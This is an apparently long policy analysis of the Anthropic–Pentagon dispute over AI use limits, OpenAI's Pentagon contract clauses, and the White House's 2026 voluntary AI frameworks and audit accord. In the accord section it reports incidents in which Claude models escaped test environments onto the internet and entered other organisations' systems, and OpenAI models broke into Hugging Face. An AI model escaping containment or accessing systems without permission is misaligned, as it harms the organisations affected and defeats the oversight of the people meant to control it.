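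The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin considered the whole campaign against the company, including the ban on unrelated business with contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is closer to an ordinary choice of supplier.

But the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that Anthropic had no meaningful notice before the government acted, while the majority in Washington found that it had prompt notice and a fair chance to object. They also disagreed about motive. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI.

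Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, predicted on March 2 that the designation would fail. They were right about only one of the two courts. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider ban is unlawful. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely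 because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Did the Pentagon's terms change?

Anthropic did not get the contract it wanted. Hegseth's January order, issued seven weeks before the refusal, applied to every AI supplier, and when he announced the designation he again demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose.

The closest thing to a concession was the clause on commercially bought data that OpenAI had added to its own Pentagon contract by March 2. Amodei had used government purchases of such data as his example on February 26, and his refusal had made the gap in the law a public issue, so the refusal may well have helped produce the clause. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because OpenAI also had its own reasons for wanting stronger terms.

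Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would have had limited control, since it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The two restrictions gave the company grounds to object, and perhaps made officials more cautious, but they could not physically prevent either restricted use.

There is also little sign that the limits had hindered the military. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not been a barrier to the armed forces adopting its models. If so, the refusal protected against future uses more than current ones.

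### Did rivals fill the gap?

OpenAI signed in Anthropic's place within hours, but replacing Claude took longer. Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition and expected Anthropic to keep providing its services during that time. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he did not think another supplier could immediately do the same job.

The government soon wanted Anthropic's newest technology too, although Trump had written in February that it would not do business with the company again. In April Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17.

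Officials returned to Anthropic because Mythos was useful to them, and by then Lin's injunction had lifted the ban, so the refusal should not be credited with this change. Anthropic later signed the White House accord, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

### What did refusing cost?

Anthropic's direct loss was a share of an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years, but it is unclear how large a share. According to the Clearinghouse's history of the case, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But government lawyers argued in Lin's court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, which Lin attributed to her injunction.

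The punishment threatened a much larger loss. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic made this forecast while asking for protection, and assumed that all the measures would take effect. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had been shielding the company.

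Some of the damage came quickly. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The September ruling may cause further losses. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely.

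Whether refusal caused these losses depends on which court was right about the government's motive. If Lin was right, the government was largely punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. If the D.C. Circuit was right, refusing an essential term was enough to cause the losses. The government told Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly, which supports the second reading. Lin did not believe the government, partly because private negotiations had stayed respectful and continued even after the designation.

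A developer considering a similar refusal might reduce the risk of punishment by staying silent, but it would also give up most of the political value of refusing. If Anthropic had left quietly, the public might never have heard about the surveillance gap, and OpenAI would have faced less pressure to address it.

The dispute also harmed other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, argues that the September ruling made contractors' position more uncertain. If these fears are justified, the dispute has made it riskier for the next developer to refuse.

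### Did anyone in government adopt the red lines?

Anthropic found many allies in court. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting the company from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and 149 former judges. Many of these supporters were defending free speech or limits on executive power, and did not necessarily agree with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance.

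Neither court made the red lines binding on the Pentagon. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for them in public, but her order lets the Pentagon buy from suppliers that have no such limits. She did not rule on whether the red lines were wise, and the D.C. Circuit majority left that judgement to the president and the secretary.

Only legislation or a change in Pentagon policy could apply the limits to every supplier. Even then, the refusal's contribution would be hard to measure. Amodei noted in his February statement that government purchases of Americans' data had already drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. That earlier opposition would be partly responsible for any new law against the practice, and the publicity from Anthropic's refusal might also have helped.

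## What influence did OpenAI gain by accepting the Pentagon's terms?

OpenAI had no agreement for classified work when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public. On February 23, 2026, four days before Anthropic's deadline, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had revived its talks with OpenAI because it might soon have to replace Claude. One source said the two sides were still "not close". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and the Pentagon began negotiating the deal on February 25 and signed it on February 27.

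OpenAI said it signed partly because the US military needs strong AI models, as its potential adversaries are adopting them. It had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready. OpenAI said it also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI developers, so it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic.

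### What the February clauses forbid

The first clause in the contract excerpts OpenAI has published lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The requirement to follow the law rules out only uses that were already illegal. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the other two conditions add almost nothing, because the Pentagon decides what its operations require and would probably write the safety protocols too. OpenAI would struggle to detect a breach even if it saw the request, because the legality of a search can depend on facts missing from the request, such as whether a court has approved it. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that during an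 operation the government is the first, and often the only, interpreter of the law.

The weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. The clause also covers only weapons that the model directs "independently", so it would probably not apply if the model proposed targets and an officer approved them. This use is realistic, since Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign against Iran. OpenAI might notice targeting requests on its servers, but it would depend on the Pentagon to tell it how much a human controlled the weapon afterwards.

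OpenAI's third red line is against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract bars the model from making such a decision only if existing rules already require human approval. Here too, OpenAI could see the model's answer but might not know whether an official had reviewed it before acting.

For intelligence work, the February text required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, along with the main surveillance statutes and an executive order on intelligence. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and limited domestic law enforcement to what the law already allows the military to do. But it did not mention data that the government buys. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that this omitted the location, browsing and financial records that data brokers sell, the kind of data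 Amodei had warned about. OpenAI might see such records pass through its system without knowing where the Pentagon got them.

### What the March language added

The deal provoked an immediate backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, Tillipman reports, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract and told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

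On March 2 OpenAI published the new wording. The first sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data.

Lawyers generally thought the new language was better than the February text, but they disagreed about how much it would restrain the Pentagon. Mowshowitz collected several of their reactions. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said it significantly improved the surveillance terms and noted that it did nothing about weapons. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought a limit on commercial data would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

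Carson then described how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around the clause. It cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines "surveillance" mainly as intercepting communications, so analysing purchased location data wouldn't count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single search for people who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York might be allowed.

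Tillipman worried most about the word "intentionally". The published text does not define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that information about Americans was only a by-product of a broader task. She also thought the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", probably leaves the Pentagon to decide what the ban means.

This clause gives OpenAI more to enforce than any other. OpenAI's filters could look for repeated searches about a particular American, although a single search of the kind Carson described would be harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Mowshowitz argues that the clause also lets OpenAI justify safeguards based on its own interpretation of the ban, which could restrain the Pentagon more than the wording does.

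OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two published sentences contains this exclusion. If it is only an assurance, the Pentagon could abandon it more easily than it could a contract term.

### Does the contract fix today's law in place?

Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, defended the company's claim that the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force at signing. She said OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law on that date.

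Howard and Versweyveld reply that the published wording doesn't fix the applicable law at one date. When a contract refers to lawful conduct, courts normally apply the law in force at the time of the conduct. Parties that want to use the law of a different date can name that date in a "freezing clause". The published excerpts contain no such clause, and experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in a US government contract.

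Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1996. During the savings and loan crisis, regulators promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. The banks' contracts required them to follow "all applicable statutes", and the Court read this as including later statutes. Congress was free to change the rules, but the government might owe damages if it did.

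*Winstar* does not fully fit OpenAI's case, because there a new law took away something the government had promised, whereas OpenAI is worried about new rules that permit more. If Congress allowed more autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's models in them, because no law would force it to use those models. The Pentagon could therefore have agreed to a fixed standard without limiting Congress, but the published text doesn't clearly show that it did.

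OpenAI's best evidence that it gained influence is a sentence in the contract that cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023. Mowshowitz accepts that this sentence might keep the 2023 version in force under the contract even if the Pentagon changes the directive. Howard and Versweyveld think it only describes the directive. Even on OpenAI's reading, the sentence would preserve a duty to test autonomous weapons before using them, and would not ban them.

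Most outside lawyers who commented on the February text rejected OpenAI's interpretation. Tillipman was more cautious, saying nobody could tell how a freeze would work without seeing the full agreement. An unpublished clause could still prove OpenAI right, though the company had a strong incentive to publish the wording that best supported its claim.

### What the technical terms add

OpenAI relies more on its control of the system than on these clauses. A filter can block a forbidden use before it happens, whereas a lawsuit over a breach of contract would come months or years later.

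OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, so they are unsuitable for a weapon that has to work without a connection. But the Pentagon could still use them to choose targets before launching a weapon. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic saw little value in the cloud-only restriction because it expected such models to run in the cloud anyway.

OpenAI also runs its own safeguards, which it calls its "safety stack", and decides which models to deploy. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told employees on February 27 that the government would not force a model to do something it had refused. These terms are probably OpenAI's best grounds for claiming stronger protection than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz believed in March that Anthropic's engineers could monitor the Pentagon's requests too, but it is undisputed in Anthropic's court case that they could not. In an academic paper, Tillipman (2026) concludes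 that OpenAI's technical control may restrain the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted would have.

However, the Pentagon might object if a filter blocked a lawful request. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It is unclear from the published excerpts whether the filter or the permission for all lawful purposes would take precedence. Anthropic had worried about this conflict. According to Mowshowitz, both sides in its negotiations believed that a contract allowing every lawful use would bar the developer from deliberately building safeguards to refuse one.

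Altman's remarks to employees in early March suggest that OpenAI's control depends partly on the Pentagon's goodwill. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

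The third protection is OpenAI's staff with security clearances. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract document dated February 27 that allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Their stated job is to help government employees set up and use the system, which may let them notice misuse but is different from inspecting users. The government redacted the document's entire "System Oversight" section, which might explain what OpenAI can check.

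If OpenAI did find a breach, it could stop supplying the system. Tillipman notes that the forbidden use would already have happened by then, and that the Pentagon might not let a supplier leave. She cites a report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

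In September 2026, documents from a freedom of information lawsuit raised doubts about OpenAI's control of its safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in one version of the contract. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6 indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number.

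OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract did not contain it.

The Pentagon changed its account of whether the documents it released were final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the documents it received were not marked as drafts. When it asked whether this version was final, the government's lawyer said that both sides had signed it. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested in an interview that there had been a mix-up. The Pentagon eventually agreed with OpenAI that it had released drafts by mistake.

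The Intercept has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. But the Pentagon's lawyer did confirm the document before retracting that confirmation. The government heavily redacted the papers it released, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's account against the final text.

If OpenAI's account is correct, it persuaded the Pentagon to drop a demand that would have weakened its safeguards, which is good evidence that it had influence. If the phrase was in a signed contract, OpenAI's claim to have full discretion over those safeguards looks much weaker. Either way, the documents show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused.

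### What came of OpenAI's requests

OpenAI's clearest gain is the surveillance language. Axios reported that when OpenAI announced the language, the two sides had agreed on it but not formally signed it. In September Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three of OpenAI's red lines, but he did not publish the full text.

OpenAI's request for equal terms had a mixed result, and the Pentagon already wanted something similar. In February, before OpenAI signed, Michael said he was talking to all four leading developers to get them to "the same baseline", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Anthropic was not among the eight, which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its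 classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection.

These companies accepted a common standard for what the Pentagon may do, but there is no public evidence that they all received OpenAI's safeguards. The standard came from Hegseth's January order, so OpenAI can't take much credit for it.

OpenAI failed to protect Anthropic. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and Altman kept pressing the Pentagon to offer Anthropic the same terms. Hegseth made the designation official anyway. A Pentagon official blamed Anthropic for the failure to reach a deal, telling Axios that the company had "personal vendettas".

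OpenAI also expected a seat on a new working group. In its March 2 update, it said the Pentagon planned to bring together leaders from AI developers, cloud companies and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. There appears to be no public report that the group has met, and it has led to no known change in the Pentagon's rules. The group may have met privately, but so far there is no public evidence that it has given OpenAI influence.

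OpenAI could already advise the Pentagon before the February deal. The Intercept's documents show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed in July 2025 to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. In return, they could receive briefings on military plans. Anthropic therefore had a similar advisory role, but the Pentagon still demanded the new terms, which Anthropic refused.

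Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that such arrangements create a conflict of interest. Companies have a commercial stake in the risks they assess, and Khlaaf thinks independent assessors would serve the public better. On this view, more influence for OpenAI would not necessarily improve oversight.

OpenAI's models are now also used for unclassified work at the Pentagon, but the February deal did not win the company that business. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had already said in December 2025 that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would be added. The dispute stopped the plan for Claude, so accepting the Pentagon's terms may have helped OpenAI keep its place.

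Wider use could give OpenAI more leverage if staff come to depend on its models, but the Pentagon is trying to prevent that dependence. Michael said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With several suppliers on its classified networks, the Pentagon can more easily ignore OpenAI's objections or replace the company.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since supported legislation as well. In July, the company published principles that repeated its red lines and backed laws on the highest-risk military uses of AI. The principles describe companies' role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone", which is close to the Pentagon's own position on who should decide.

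### What Google and xAI accepted

xAI signed before OpenAI did, and accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems. Google reached its agreement in late April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Google's terms as more permissive than OpenAI's, largely because Google had reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asked.

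| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted use** | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses | All lawful uses |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Banned where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | No terms public |
| **Surveillance of Americans** | Intentional domestic surveillance banned | Mass surveillance "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | No terms public |
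| **Control of safeguards** | OpenAI | Google, which adjusts them at the government's request | No terms public |
| **Evidence** | Excerpts that OpenAI published | Press reports | Press reports |

Google's reported wording, quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, has one advantage over OpenAI's published weapons clause because it covers target selection, which OpenAI's clause doesn't mention. But the "should not" in Google's wording is weaker than a ban, and someone has to decide what oversight is "appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers objected to similar language in their own negotiations because they thought "as appropriate" would let the Pentagon escape the limits.

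The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google told the Washington Examiner that providing its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*).

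These comparisons are provisional. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that Google has never confirmed the terms and that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from one anonymous source. The Intercept found no section on system oversight in the Google and xAI documents it received, but it was still waiting for both companies' classified contracts, which are the ones to compare with OpenAI's.

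### What OpenAI might have won without Anthropic's refusal

OpenAI negotiated while the Pentagon was preparing to lose the only AI model then working on its classified networks. Days earlier, the two sides had been far from a deal. Anthropic's refusal made OpenAI more valuable to the Pentagon, which may be why Michael let the company keep control of its safeguards. The refusal also helped OpenAI after it signed, by making surveillance a public issue and giving critics a rival to compare OpenAI with. Without that pressure, Altman might not have gone back to ask for the March language, and the Pentagon might not have agreed to it.

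But the crisis could also have weakened OpenAI's position. The Pentagon was threatening to punish another developer for insisting on two limits, so OpenAI had reason to avoid asking for the same limits in the same form. OpenAI also negotiated in about three days. With more time and no threat to the industry, it might have obtained clearer wording on weapons.

The other developers' deals are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Google signed two months later, after the Pentagon had already signed OpenAI and xAI, and reportedly got weaker control over its safeguards than OpenAI did. That may be because OpenAI benefited from the Pentagon's urgent need for a replacement, or because Google asked for less. xAI signed just before the deadline, when the Pentagon also needed a replacement, but there are no reports that it sought any limits. All three companies negotiated after Anthropic had begun resisting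 the Pentagon's demand, so none of their contracts shows what the Pentagon would have offered if every developer had been willing to accept.

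## What did developers give and get in Washington's 2026 voluntary frameworks?

The White House has made two arrangements with AI developers that it describes as voluntary. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked developers to let the government see their most advanced models before release. In the September accord, six companies promised to monitor and audit their own models. Neither arrangement involves a government purchase, so a developer that declines loses no sale. But the events of June showed that the government can pressure developers in other ways.

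### What the June order asked for

Trump signed the order after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The Al Habtoor Research Centre says the order asks companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before public release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so the threshold rises as the technology improves.

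The order also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can work together to find and fix software flaws. Just Security, a legal analysis site, points out that the provisions for both the clearinghouse and the model reviews use the word "voluntary".

Early access gives officials time to learn what a model can do before criminals or foreign governments can use it. The developer reveals an unreleased product and may have to delay its launch while rivals catch up. In return, the developer could hope for a smoother release and some influence over the detailed framework, which the administration still had to write when Trump signed the order.

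The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on model reviews authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, so Americans as well as foreigners lost access. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, and Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on July 1.

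OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, goes further and says the government vetted them.

OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". It said cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

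Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, both shorter than the 30 days in the order. Anthropic's interruption was probably more disruptive, since customers lost a product they were already using. OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can criticise the process openly and still get its model cleared, though there is no sign that the criticism changed the process.

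### Is this licensing without a statute?

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that none of the government's steps created such a system by itself, but argues that the steps work together. After June 12, a developer that received a government request knew what might happen if it refused. OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in form, but it came two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's models off the market. When the administration then cleared GPT-5.6, its decision worked much like a licence.

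People with quite different politics have concluded that the voluntary testing programme became a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had made this argument by June 26. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the programme would become compulsory approval, and thought the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved the prediction correct. Lawfare's October analysis reached the same conclusion.

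The order alone could not lawfully require licences. According to Just Security, the administration would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Without one, courts would quickly block a licensing system. Export controls have a basis in statute, though Congress did not write it with the domestic release of AI models in mind. The government can therefore keep the order voluntary and use export controls when it wants to stop a release. This also makes the system hard to challenge, because a company that has agreed to a request has no binding order to contest in court.

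The administration responds that the order's disclaimer is accurate. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The timing partly supports this answer. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework only in early August, so it can't have imposed the June measures as a penalty for refusing to join. There may also have been a good security reason for restricting Mythos. The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

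The administration weakened its own case by keeping the framework secret. Several senators have sent letters asking what it contains, as did the policy advocates who wrote to Trump in September. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell what would earn approval, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. The Center for American Progress warns that the public might never learn of it if the government approved the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model but excluded its Democratic counterpart. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

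Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the government shapes the industry case by case without spelling out the rules. The order is weak both because it gives the government little formal power and because it gives developers little protection against arbitrary decisions. A stricter law could leave developers better off if it came with published standards and a right of appeal.

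Critics of the June arrangement disagree about what should replace it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees, but calls the Fable shutdown the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release.

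AEI, a free-market think tank, opposes government vetting altogether. It would let standards emerge from the industry's own experience, which it admits would be slower and messier than licensing. It worries that a licensing system would come to protect established companies. RANE is more concerned about China, arguing that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

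### The accord's four layers

The accord is closer to what AEI wants because it lets the companies set the standards. Mascellino gives the fullest account of its text, which sets out four layers of control. The dates below come from Stan's account of the December meeting between the companies and the administration's task force.

| Layer | What it has to do | Who checks it | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
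| **Internal controls** | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | The internal team and the outside auditor | Announce a roadmap by December 31; have minimum standards by January 31 |
| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | The board committee | Form the team by December 31 |
| **Outside auditor** | Assess independently whether the controls work | The board committee, which receives its reports | Hire the auditor by December 31 |
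| **Board committee** | Oversee the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems | No outside body | Aim to meet by January 31 |

"Alignment" here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The first layer covers risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.

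That last requirement was a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Three of the six signatories were therefore promising to prevent something their own models had already done.

On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, the internal team and the auditor would also report to a committee of directors, so the directors would hear such warnings too. This could help, but only if the directors are willing to overrule the executives, perhaps by delaying a profitable release.

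The third layer has a more obvious gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit a model, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask for a test so narrow that it left out the main risks, and still keep the same promise as a developer that paid for a thorough examination.

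Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements. Her criticism is still persuasive, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. She also warns that very expensive audits would shut out smaller developers, which is close to AEI's concern about licensing.

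All the reports that Mascellino describes go to the board committee, and under the four layers, none go to the government or the public. Outsiders may therefore learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor found, unless the company decides to release the findings. The accord's rules are public, but its four layers give officials no right to examine anything. Officials can examine a model under the June arrangement, whose rules are secret.

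### What happens if a company breaks its promise?

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex, but the accord's third layer depends on an outsider doing that.

Trump also said the government would "nab" models that people used for harm, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. These agencies investigate crimes and foreign threats, so they would have little reason to act against a company that hired a weak auditor or ignored the auditor's report. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to act if a company deceived customers about its compliance.

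Signatories can still face lawsuits over harm their models cause. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic warned prospective investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But these risks come from ordinary law and would exist without the accord, and whether a company keeps its promises doesn't necessarily determine whether it is sued or loses.

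The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, is the nearest thing to an enforcer. Trump announced it in early October, with Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge and Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It can call the companies to meetings and embarrass one that falls behind. It could also remind them of what happened to Anthropic in June, though there is no public evidence that it has.

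### What the December deadlines added

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. The promised follow-up meeting on December 3, about nine weeks later, produced them. A company that misses a deadline will have broken a specific promise that reporters and legislators can check.

Some of the promises are much easier to keep than others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by January 31, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its promise. Each company has to announce a plan for its controls by December 31, but the controls don't have to be working by then. The minimum standards due in January are "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own.

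The White House also changed the name of one signatory. In September, Mascellino, Basu and Duball all listed xAI, with Elon Musk signing for it. The December statement named SpaceX, which owns xAI. The same people will presumably do the work, but the name matters for the fourth layer because, if the promise belongs to SpaceX, the committee would come from a board that also oversees a rocket business.

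The government also gained from the meeting, because the companies lent their technical reputations to its reassurance on a subject outside the accord's four layers. According to the White House, the companies joined the task force in repeating that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment may well be right.

### How much did the developers shape the text?

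Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord, with some help from Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials. Companies had also been talking to the White House for some time. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the two sides were working on secret safety measures, and that large technology companies were offering ideas so they would keep getting federal contracts. The talks gave developers a chance to influence policy, but also a commercial reason to propose measures the administration would like.

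No public account appears to trace a particular clause of the accord to those talks. The text suits the companies, which choose their own auditors and report to their own boards. But the administration wanted them to police themselves anyway, so it is hard to say which side influenced the other.

Anthropic's influence is also hard to find in the text. Amodei's comment that the accord was "a start" sounded like a reservation, and Basu contrasted it with the satisfaction of Trump's adviser David Sacks, but it was hardly a protest. Duball quotes Zuckerberg, who wrote the accord, telling reporters that it "is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

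The companies may have more influence over what comes next, because the accord leaves much to their regular standards meetings, including what counts as an adequate audit. Anthropic could use those meetings to argue for stricter definitions, but another company could argue for easier audits, and the six competitors may settle on whatever the least willing of them will accept.

### Did the accord take the place of a law?

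Signing the accord does not give the government a model, so any harm from signing would come mostly from how the endorsement affects legislators.

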